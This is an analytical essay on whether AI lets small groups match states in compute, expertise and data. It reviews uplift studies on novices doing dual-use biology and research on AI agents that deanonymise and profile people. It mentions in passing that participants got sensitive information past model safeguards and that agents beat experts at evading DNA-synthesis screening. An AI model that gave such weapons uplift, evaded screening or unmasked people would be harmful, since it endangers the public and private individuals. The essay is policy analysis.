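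There is not enough AI capacity for every small group to have a hundred AI workers. If ten million groups each spent $1 million a year at current prices, they would use roughly 40% to 80% of the capacity that Li and Bye describe, leaving much less for companies, governments and the training of new models. They would probably drive up the price or have to settle for cheaper models. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) estimates that demand is already growing much faster than supply. A budget that buys a hundred workers' hours for one group might buy far fewer if every group spent as much.

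Companies, rather than states, own most of this hardware. The largest known AI data centre is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), it has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Meta is building a centre more than twice as large. Epoch AI estimates that all of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 was equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s. The companies that develop the leading models often rent chips, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* counts the compute they use separately from the compute they own. Epoch AI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025.

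A state that wants a million AI workers usually has to buy their labour from AI companies, as a small group would. It can buy only what the companies will sell, unless it uses its legal powers over them or builds its own data centres, the largest of which take about two years to build. If AI labour were all that mattered, a state's most serious rivals would be the big AI companies, and a small group would be far behind both.

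A group that wants to avoid depending on these companies can run an open-weight model on its own machines, but a shortage of memory chips is making such machines more expensive. A running model has to keep its parameters and a record of the text it has already read in fast memory. Agents need a lot of this memory because they go back over the same long documents and instructions at every step. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, compared with 1.4 trillion for people. Downing warns that this usage will worsen the existing shortage. AI chip makers are competing for the same memory. Memory made up 52% of their component spending at the start of 2024 and 63% by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

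A small group may get less AI labour for its money by buying older chips. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that in Nvidia's own tests, one GB300 chip ran 57.5 agents at once, while the older H200 ran 1.4. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, so twenty GB300s would use up much of a $1 million budget before the group had paid for servers or electricity. On Nvidia's figures, those twenty chips could run more than a thousand agents, while a data centre with a million of them could run tens of millions.

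### Why the largest investors get there first

The same pattern holds for training. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) present a simple model of rising training efficiency. A developer who invests an amount of money *i* in compute gets *f*ₕ(*i*) operations from the hardware available at the time, and the available algorithms turn those operations into performance *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)). As chips and algorithms improve, the same money buys better performance.

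As AI performance per dollar improves, there are two effects. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that each developer gets better results for the same spending. This includes the richest developers, so they move ahead while others catch up to their earlier level.

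The largest investors get new AI abilities first, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that training a model with some new ability initially costs $1 billion, and that training efficiency improves tenfold each year. A developer that spends $100 million on each model gets the ability after one year, a company that spends $1 million gets it after three, and an individual who spends $10,000 gets it after five. By then, the developer's $100 million buys a model that would have cost $10 trillion at the start. The individual has caught up with where the developer was four years earlier, and the developer still spends 10,000 times as much.

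Pilz and colleagues simplify their model with three assumptions, none of which is quite true. Two of them understate the gap between the leading developers and everyone else. One is that spending stays constant, but the leaders have increased theirs. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training frontier models is still rising 3.5-fold a year. The other is that everyone benefits equally from new techniques, but the leading developers increasingly keep their discoveries secret, and some design their own chips.

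The remaining assumption is that people can use only models they have trained themselves. Dropping it helps small groups a great deal. A group with $10,000 can't train a frontier model, but it can rent one by the token if the provider allows it, or download an open-weight model. A small group's access to AI therefore depends more on what the largest developers decide to release than on the falling cost of training.

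Smaller developers can also catch up with the leaders on tasks where little improvement is left to make. Programs that recognise handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a developer with a thousand times as much compute gains almost nothing by using it on that problem. On other tasks, improvement is still possible but has little practical value. A content filter that already catches nearly all harmful phrases does not become much more useful when the model behind it improves.

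Pilz and colleagues point out that even a small lead can be worth a great deal in contests such as financial trading or lawsuits. They also suggest that leading AI companies could use their better models to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. This would protect a state only if the companies shared what they found. The approach might fail in fields such as biotechnology, where a weaker model could perhaps design a toxin for which a stronger model could not find a cure.

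The economist Alex Tabarrok thinks open-weight models threaten the leading developers less than they seem to, because newer frontier models are also cheaper to run at any given level of performance (*The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, 2026). This gives ordinary customers a reason to stay with those developers, but it matters less to people who choose open-weight models so that nobody can cut off their access.

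### How long the lead lasts

Open-weight models follow the leading closed ones by months. Small groups might be many years behind if the leading developers released nothing and these groups had to wait for training to become cheap. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The best closed models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024, so at that pace 8 points is nearly seven months' progress. The average lag was around three months in October 2025, and there is little sign so far that it is widening as Hammond expected it to by 2030.

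The lag is longer for some of the skills that would be most useful against a state. Epoch AI found that GLM 5.3, the best open-weight model at cyber tasks in October 2026, scored only as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. *How far behind are open models?*, which compares results from 17 benchmarks, finds a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train their models to do well on public questions, sometimes without meaning to, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how the models would do on new work.

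An open-weight model can trail closed models by only a few months and still score well below the best of them. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, level with GPT-5.4, a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. But Claude Fable 5 scored 60, as yaroslavvb (2026) notes in *How far behind is open-source AI?*. This gap may not matter for much everyday work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM 5.3 and another open-weight model, Kimi K3, can do many of the programming and agent tasks that raised Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion.

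The largest open-weight models still need expensive servers, so it takes longer for the same performance to reach ordinary computers. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models released no more than a year earlier. But a single card cannot run thousands of agents at a useful speed, so a group that wanted that many would still have to buy or rent many chips.

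All of these comparisons use models that the public can test. Developers have new models before they release them, and may never release some. According to Epoch AI's data, OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but did not release it until April 2025. An open-weight model that matched o3 four months after its release would have come nearly eight months after the announcement. The data also include Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, a system for mathematics that the company had announced but not released, and that has no score on the index. No comparable public measure shows how far ahead withheld models are. A small group cannot use them unless it has an insider at the developer, and a state may have to ask the company for access.

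### What small models can already do

Someone who wants to disrupt a state may not need a model near the frontier. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) collected benchmark scores for more than 5,000 open-weight models and found that the model size needed for a given score had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri then estimated the computing power needed to produce content with AI for harmful campaigns, including disinformation, voice-cloning fraud, faked images and spear-phishing (deceptive messages tailored to a particular victim).

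Puri based each campaign on a real case, such as automated disinformation about Brexit. He broke each case down into the posts, images and recordings it required, then measured the computing power that small models used to generate similar material. Most of the campaigns would have needed no more than a single Nvidia V100, an old data-centre chip, or an Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop chip. Ten V100s would have been enough for even the highest estimates, and Puri found that they would cost only thousands of dollars on eBay.

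This is good evidence that computing power would not stop a small group from attempting these campaigns, but weaker evidence that the campaigns would succeed. Puri assumed models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and accepts that nobody has fully proved they are good enough. The benchmark scores are inconclusive, because developers may have tuned their models to the tests, and the best model on the leaderboard scored only 52%. Some experiments with people are more persuasive. In one that Puri cites, models with as few as 7 billion parameters changed people's political views more than a human control group did. In another, people correctly identified faked images only about 60% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%.

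Specialised models can also be powerful without being large. Pilz and colleagues note that training AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about a thousandth of the computing power used to train GPT-3. They warn that similar tools could help someone develop a biological weapon. A limit on large-scale compute would do little to stop a small group from obtaining such a model.

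## Does AI remove the need for scarce experts?

A small group that can afford a capable model may still not know what to ask it, or whether to believe the answers. The need for experts has also protected society, because very few experts want to do great harm themselves, and those asked to work on a harmful project can refuse, do the work badly or tell the police.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that AI makes novices much better at specialist work done on a computer. In mid-2025 it helped them much less in a laboratory, though newer models would probably do better. Most of this evidence comes from biology, because AI companies and governments are especially worried about biological weapons. It is an imperfect guide to cognitive work, since making a weapon also takes materials and manual skill.

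### Ability and motive

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, gave an early version of the warning in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). He argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would put mass destruction within reach of individuals. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and secret information, and chemical and biological weapons had usually required large programmes. Joy thought the new technologies would require only knowledge.

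Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes, writes in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that people have made similar predictions about every major advance in biotechnology since the 1980s. She thinks they have consistently underestimated how much skill the work takes. But people still had to know how to use the earlier techniques, and AI can advise them on that, so the history is only a rough guide to what AI will do.

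In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, quotes Joy and develops the argument. Mass destruction requires both motive and ability, and Amodei suspects that people with one tend to lack the other. Someone who could release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner might commit a school shooting but could not do the biology. Amodei fears that AI will give the loner this ability by guiding them through the work over weeks or months, much as technical support helps someone fix a computer.

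As an invented example, suppose that 10,000 people in a country of 50 million have the skill to cause a catastrophe, and that one person in a million wants to. If skill and motive were unrelated, the expected number of people with both would be 0.01. If AI gave everyone the skill, it would be 50. The number rises mostly because more people have the skill, so the argument doesn't require experts to be unusually peaceful. If they are, the starting figure is even lower.

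Amodei mentions two exceptions, Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician who sent bombs and evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, and Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001. States have found plenty of experts willing to build terrible weapons, because states can offer salaries, legal protection and a patriotic reason. The reluctance of experts has therefore restrained loners and small groups more than it has restrained states. If AI removes that restraint, small groups will gain expert help that states mostly had already.

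### Is the information already public?

Amodei rejects the claim, which sceptics made when Anthropic began to discuss biological risks in 2023, that everything an attacker could learn from a model was already on Google. He says some key steps and much of the practical know-how were never there, and that by the end of 2023 models were providing more than Google could for some steps.

Researchers can measure uplift, or how much AI raises a person's chance of completing a task, by comparing the results of a group that has only the internet with those of a group that also has AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that some people use "uplift study" and "randomised trial" interchangeably. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't.

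In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Ten had no scientific background and alternated between working with AI and without it. The other 47 had technical backgrounds, and each typically did one task under one condition. Across eight sets of problems, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Most participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

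The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores. This comparison favors the novices, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI. But the models often did better alone than with a novice's help. A person may need very little competence to get an answer to this kind of problem, provided they let the model work alone and accept its answer.

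The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found a large effect on planning. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the odds of writing a feasible plan for a virology experiment were 4.7 times as high for non-experts using AI as for a group using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported that AI made success almost five times more likely, but that treats a ratio of odds as a ratio of probabilities. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 54% of the AI group would have, which is 2.7 times the rate.

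Amodei's argument is stronger here because both studies gave the comparison group internet access. Even if all the information was online, novices without AI were much worse at finding it and putting it together. But a correct plan can still fail when someone tries to carry it out.

### Why good instructions may not be enough

Amodei says that sceptics then fell back on a second objection, that models could not help from start to finish. The main reason for thinking so is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people gain by doing and find hard to write down. An experienced laboratory worker may see at a glance that a cell culture is unhealthy without being able to say how they know. Experts also leave steps out of written instructions because they do not notice themselves doing those steps. A model that learned from those instructions may have the same gaps, and a novice who follows its advice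 may not be able to tell when it is wrong.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a Soviet case in which one institute designed an anthrax weapon and a factory in Kazakhstan had to produce it. The factory received detailed instructions and samples, yet took five years to succeed. Its staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until scientists from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to local equipment and conditions took another three years of experiments. The staff were professionals backed by a superpower, so a beginner with equally good instructions would presumably have done worse.

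Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that wanted to kill on an enormous scale, had money and trained scientists. In 1995, its members released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and injuring hundreds more. The cult also tried to make biological weapons, but these are not known to have killed anyone. Amodei concludes that contagious agents were beyond the abilities of even groups like this.

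Aum's scientists did not refuse to help the cult, which is also a reason not to rely on experts' consciences. We cannot tell from a single case whether AI would have made the difference. A model might have caught mistakes that the scientists missed, but it could not have given them years of practice or removed their need for secrecy. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that secrecy is a serious handicap because covert programmes tend to be organised in ways that make learning harder. Her examples of Aum, Iraq and the Soviet Union suggest that the mere threat of an inspection or police visit can make a programme stop work, move equipment or destroy documents.

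Other researchers think tacit knowledge is a much weaker barrier. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, describe a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb. They argue that much of what people call tacit knowledge can be broken down into pieces that a model can put into words. When they questioned three models from 2024, all three gave accurate guidance on recovering a live virus. This is good evidence about the guidance, but they did not test whether a beginner could follow it.

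Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, accept that some tacit knowledge takes years to acquire, but object to treating it all alike. They work at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and estimate how long a beginner needs to learn different laboratory skills:

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
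| Following a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that the documentation does not cover | Years |

The Soviet factory's three years of adaptation fit the fourth row quite well. So the two sides disagree more about which of these skills an attacker needs than about how long they take to learn. Jia and colleagues think the simplest kinds of misuse require only the basic skills. They point out that American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that about 7,500 students a year enter a competition to engineer living things. But those students usually have teachers and do not have to hide their work.

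AI can put into words some know-how that experts have not written down. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes an experiment in tutoring. The researchers used language models to articulate experienced tutors' tacit knowledge, then randomly assigned novice tutors different versions of the guidance. Each novice replied to five students' mistakes, and the researchers judged how useful and caring the replies were. But tutoring by text is an easy case because the work is done in words. Having beginners attempt a manual task would better test the limits of advice.

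### A randomised trial in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. They randomly assigned each person to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that were safer stand-ins for the work of making a virus. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how.

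The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group was 0.79 times as likely to succeed, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculated afterwards that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

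The AI group did better on some of the less demanding measures. In that group, 68.8% kept cells growing to the required standard, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did it about six days sooner. The AI group also tended to get further through the tasks they did not finish. The researchers pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one.

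Participants with AI lost some confidence in it between the second week and the eighth, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits the idea that people learn manual skills better by watching than by reading. Heavy users of AI did no better at growing cells than light users, which may mean that they didn't know how to get good advice from it.

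Bad advice was part of the problem too. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. In one task, participants had to work out on a computer which pieces of DNA to use before assembling them by hand. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as asking for the right materials, of whom only 12 completed the task. Many of the 56 had also asked for the wrong pieces and then used them, so bench work caused fewer of the failures than those figures suggested. Only 29 made their last attempt with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded.

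The people who got the plan right were probably more capable than the rest, so 41% may overstate how well the others would have done with better advice. Still, a correct plan would have given many of them a chance of success that they didn't have. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of these mistakes and handled badly worded questions much better. They expect a new trial to find more uplift.

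Amodei answers the second objection by citing Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025, which suggested AI was "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. Models from the same period did not show so clear a benefit in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate is consistent with a doubling but makes a tripling look unlikely, although Anthropic may have been measuring different skills. Amodei thinks models without safeguards may soon be able to guide someone with a technical degree, but no biology degree, through the whole process. The trial cannot show whether he is right, because participants were given a working laboratory and the materials, and did not have to combine the tasks into one project. The objection was reasonable in mid-2025 and is weaker now, but measuring how much weaker will take a trial with newer models.

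### Suppliers and patience

A third objection is that society can stop attackers by controlling what they buy. Companies that make genetic material to order, for example, could check what each customer requests. Amodei supports requiring these checks, but notes that the American government did not do so when he wrote. He cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing part of a pandemic virus.

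His reply shows that the safeguard was missing, not that it would fail. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a policy analysis which found that denying information and materials might stop a lone attacker but would mostly not stop a state. Controls on suppliers could therefore preserve part of the state's advantage even if AI gave everyone the same advice. But they would need frequent updating. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a research review, reports that AI agents did better than the median expert at a test of evading this kind of screening. Amodei seems right to conclude that screening should supplement safeguards on AI models rather than replace them.

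The objection Amodei takes most seriously is that violent people may not attempt a biological attack. Most lone attackers are disturbed and impulsive, and may not manage months of careful laboratory work, even with help. A biological attack could also infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular victims and doesn't suit many killers' military fantasies. Amodei accepts all this but calls it "very flimsy protection". Motives change, and ideological terrorists such as the September 11 hijackers have spent a long time preparing. He thinks that over a few years, among millions of people, somebody might well try, though he does not expect an attack as soon as one becomes possible.

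This exchange is hard to judge because so few people have attempted anything of the kind. The hijackers show that some killers are patient, but they belonged to an organisation, and organisations can sometimes recruit experts, as Aum did. They are therefore weak evidence about the untrained loner in Amodei's original argument. Patience may also matter less as AI agents take over more of the work. For now, the need for patience is probably a real obstacle for most loners, though a government would be unwise to depend on it.

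### A competent novice and a staff of specialists

Even if AI turned every novice into a competent laboratory worker, a small group would still lack most of what a state programme has. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biological weapon passes through many stages that need different skills, and a mistake at one stage can ruin the work done at the others. Teams also develop shared knowledge that no single member fully has and that tends to disappear when the team breaks up. A group could ask a model to play each specialist in turn, but somebody would have to notice when the advice for one stage did not suit the next.

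Specialists benefit from AI as well. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that scientists in neighbouring fields can use it to fill gaps in their knowledge, while experts in the field can work faster and more broadly. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents can now run some biological design software for people who could not have used it themselves, but also let experts test far more designs than before. Experts can also ask better questions than novices and are more likely to recognise a bad answer, so a state that employs a hundred of them keeps much of its lead.

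Automation could eventually remove the need for manual laboratory skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments and operate the equipment. The person making a request needs much less skill than before. But people built the laboratory, prepared and replaced its supplies, and dealt with some breakdowns. A small group that rented time in such a laboratory would still depend on experts who could refuse the job or report it.

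AI may come much closer to supplying a state's range of specialists in the many kinds of cognitive work that need no laboratory. The same model can translate a document, write software and explain a point of tax law, but it can be hard to know whether it has done these tasks well. Some results are easy to check without expertise. For example, a correctly deciphered message makes sense, and a program meant to break into a computer either gets in or doesn't. But a plan for rationing food may look convincing to a novice and fail six months later, for reasons an experienced official would have seen at once.

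## Can small groups get the data that states have?

Small groups can now get a lot of information that is public or for sale, and AI lets them go through it for far less money than before. They still can't get most of the information that people would not give a state unless the law required it.

Better reasoning gets more out of evidence but can't replace missing evidence. Suppose that one in ten companies of a certain kind hides a tax evader, and that the honest and dishonest ones look identical in public records. The chance that a particular company is hiding a tax evader remains one in ten, however long someone studies those records. A clerk with the company's bank statements might find out in an afternoon whether it is.

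### What states hold

| State data | Tasks that depend on it | What a small group can use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Tax records | Finding undeclared income | Company accounts, property registers, signs of spending |
| Health records | Tracking an epidemic, spotting a drug's rare side effects | Published statistics, volunteers' data |
| Border records | Establishing where a suspect has travelled | Photographs, social media posts |
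| Intercepted communications | Learning what an opponent plans in private | Public statements, leaks |
| Classified archives | Comparing a new event with decades of secret reports | Declassified files, memoirs |
| Spy satellites | Watching a military base | Commercial satellite images |
| Legal power to demand data | Answering a question that no existing record answers | Voluntary replies |

The power to demand data is probably the most valuable of these, because officials can use it to fill gaps as they find them. An investigator who notices a payment to an unknown account can order the bank to name the holder. A small group that notices the same payment has to guess who the holder is or hope that someone tells them.

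States don't always use their data well, as with the health department whose staff could not share files. Their intelligence agencies may do better. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* concludes that they appear to use AI to make sense of vast amounts of public and private data, but they do so almost entirely in secret, so outsiders can't tell how well it works.

### What anyone can see or buy

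Detailed satellite images were once available almost only to states, but companies now sell them. In 2021, researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California used commercial images to find 119 apparent missile silos under construction in the Chinese desert. American intelligence agencies may well have known about the silos already, but a few people without their own satellite had matched them at this one task.

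Bellingcat is a group of open-source investigators, who work from information that anyone can find or buy. After a missile shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, the group similarly used photographs and videos that people had posted online to trace the launcher to a Russian brigade. An official international investigation reached the same conclusion in 2018. The official team had more evidence than Bellingcat, including wreckage, witnesses and intercepted phone calls, which helped a Dutch court convict three men of murder.

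Some state data is for sale too. In 2020 Bellingcat and its partners used phone and travel records from Russia's black market to identify security officers who had followed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny before his poisoning. This method works best against states whose officials take bribes. Elsewhere, data brokers legally sell detailed consumer profiles, though governments can buy them as well.

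Policy Horizons Canada's *AI Could Empower Non-State Actors and Overwhelm Security Organizations*, a 2025 government foresight note, suggests that AI could let new groups track and predict the movements of police and soldiers from open data. It also suggests that the law may restrict police more than it restricts those groups. This is speculation, but tests on individuals already show how much AI can find.

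### Naming anonymous people

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent on 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The researchers knew who these users were because they had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The names and links were removed before the test. The agent named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, so about one in ten of the names it gave was wrong. It declined to guess for almost all the rest. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, or roughly $1.50 to $6 for each correct name.

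Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these people were much easier to identify than most anonymous users. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, the agent correctly identified 25% and 52%. It also seems to have identified 9 of 33 scientists from interviews that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. Lermen and colleagues could not fully verify those matches.

The error rate could be far higher when most of the people being searched for can't be identified. Suppose a system correctly names half the people who are identifiable from its data, gives a wrong name for another 5%, and also names somebody for 1% of the people who are not identifiable. About 91% of its names are right if everyone is identifiable, but only about 32% are right if one person in a hundred is. A group can reduce these errors by accepting only the most confident answers, but it will then find fewer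 people. In a test that matched Reddit accounts with one another, Lermen and colleagues estimated that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their system could still find about 9% of the identifiable users with 90% of its answers correct.

A state can often order a website to hand over an account's email and IP addresses, which can confirm a guess about who owns the account or make guessing unnecessary. This advantage over small groups matters most with careful users, who reveal little that an AI agent can use but may still have left an address with the website.

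People who write a lot under their own names are easier to find. *Frontier models need only one text* (Iyyer, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 could identify who wrote 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews of scientific papers, from one review each and without searching the web. The reviews had never been public. Success depended on how much of a reviewer's other writing was in the model's training data, so the result is little evidence about people who publish nothing. AI also does better than older methods on the structured data those methods need. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that, in the sparsest version of a well-known test using Netflix film ratings, AI agents re-identified 79.2% of people, compared with 56.0% for an older matching method.

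An agent that starts with a name can find out much more. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), agents answered intrusive questions about consenting volunteers as well as professional investigators did, at one-eighteenth of the cost. According to Ifeng's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, three investigators looked into seven volunteers and scored 55% on average after about four hours, at a cost of $284. The AI reached the same score for $16 and 78% for $70. The investigators could also use AI, but they were limited to online work and could not knock on doors or telephone the neighbours.

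The researchers also had the agent write long dossiers, at about $100 each. The volunteers judged a dossier equivalent to a median of 30 hours of human work, so a group with $1 million could buy 10,000 dossiers, or some 300,000 hours of investigation. But according to Ifeng, 97% of the volunteers who read their own dossier found at least one mistake. In one, the agent found a Facebook account that a family had set up for its cat and concluded that it belonged to the volunteer's sister. A stranger might not notice that mistake, but a government official could check the family in the register of births.

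### Tracing a company's hidden owner

Suppose a company called Alder owns a block of flats, and someone wants to know who really owns it. Alder belongs to Birch, a holding company in another EU country. Birch has declared a Mr Cole as its beneficial owner, meaning the person who ultimately owns or controls it. But Cole is a front for Ms Dean, who paid for the flats.

| Step | Small group with public records | Tax authority |
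|---|---|---|
| Find Alder's owner | The company register names Birch | The same |
| Find Birch's declared owner | The ownership register names Cole, if the group may see it | Official access gives the same name |
| Test whether Cole is a front | He lives modestly and shares an office address with Dean | His tax returns show that he could not have afforded the flats |
| Find who paid | No public record | The bank must disclose the payments |

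Public data doesn't show the payment. AI can help a great deal with the data that is public, by searching registers in several languages and noticing that Cole and Dean share an address. The shared address is a reason to suspect Dean, but she might share it only because she is Cole's accountant. The bank's records would show whether the suspicion is right.

An open ownership register can be enough if the owner has declared truthfully. Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026) describes how campaigners used Slovakia's public register in 2018 to show that the Czech prime minister was the sole beneficiary of a major agricultural company. But these registers generally cover only people with at least 25% of a company's shares or votes, or some other form of control. If Dean and four friends each held a fifth of Birch, none would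 reach the 25% threshold.

The group may not even find Cole's name, because Europe is closing many of these registers to the general public. In 2022 the EU's highest court ruled against unrestricted public access to beneficial owners' details. In September 2026 it similarly ruled that countries may not put shareholders' personal data online without conditions, such as requiring viewers to have a legitimate interest in seeing it (Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-798/24* (2026)).

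Countries are at different stages of adopting the new rules. Anyone can still search Estonia's register by a person's name and discover that two apparently unrelated businesses have the same owner (Teige, *Estonia Misses EU Deadline on Company Ownership*). Bulgaria will end free public access by 17 December 2027 (Соколова and Николов, *България затваря достъпа до действителните собственици на фирмите заради ЕС*, 2026). In September, the European Commission sent formal notices to 18 countries that had missed deadlines for the rules on access or had not reported their changes (Abbott Pugh, *Two months on*, 2026). Some records are therefore closing to the public while AI is making them more useful. Journalists and campaigners may keep access by showing a legitimate interest, but a group that wants to stay anonymous will find that difficult.

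Tax authorities can also fail to trace money, especially when it passed through a country that will not cooperate. A leak can then give outsiders data that the authorities lack. The Panama Papers, which journalists published in 2016, came from a law firm's files on more than 214,000 offshore entities and exposed the dealings of more than 140 public officials. More than 370 journalists worked on the 11.5 million documents. A small group with AI might now do much of that reading, but it would still need someone to leak the files.

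### Old, secret and false information

Leaked files also go out of date. A stolen border database ends on the day of the theft, while the state's copy grows with every passport an officer scans. This matters little to a historian but a great deal to someone following a suspect. Similarly, yesterday's satellite photograph can show a missile silo that will still be there next year, but not where a mobile launcher is now.

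Some information never leaves the organisation that produced it. A ministry's draft budget or the results of a weapons test may exist only on a few internal computers. A group can use AI to estimate what these records contain, but it needs an insider or has to break in to read them.

Opponents also plant false information. According to Ifeng, the researchers behind the dossiers tried this with one volunteer, altering a birth year and home town online and thanking an invented girlfriend in a paper. The agent noticed that someone was laying false trails, and the invented girlfriend raised its costs by only 5%. This was a weak test, though, because it used mild decoys about one person. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, Britain used double agents, false radio traffic and dummy equipment to persuade Germany that the main attack would come at Calais. The British learned from decrypted German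 messages that the deception was working. A small group trying to deceive a state today would seldom be able to check its success this way.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that much of the knowledge an economy needs is unrecorded and held by people on the spot, such as a shipper who knows which lorries are travelling half-empty. This knowledge may be out of date before anyone could report it. Hayek concluded that central planners could never gather enough of it to run an economy well.

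His argument applies to states as well as small groups, since neither has this knowledge on file. But a state has teachers, police officers and tax inspectors in every district, who learn some of it at work. A few people with AI agents on a server have nobody to ask unless they recruit informants or pay for surveys.

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that advanced AI weakens Hayek's objection by turning more local knowledge into data that a head office can copy, and by letting the head office process more of that data. For example, Walmart's headquarters can now use sales data to learn things about a shop's customers that only the shopkeeper used to know.

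They put the second point into a model of a head office and *N* local managers, each with one asset, such as a shop. The head office can keep track of *K* of these assets. Coordinating an asset with the others multiplies the value of its manager's extra effort by λ, and α is the share of the uncoordinated value that the manager could produce alone. Provided that the local knowledge is transferable and the managers are alike, central ownership is certain to produce more than local ownership if

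λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With 100 shops and α = 0.2, a head office that can track only 50 of them needs λ to be above about 2.4. If AI lets it track all 100, λ only needs to be above about 1.2. When local knowledge can't be transferred at all, local ownership does better in the model, as Hayek would have expected.

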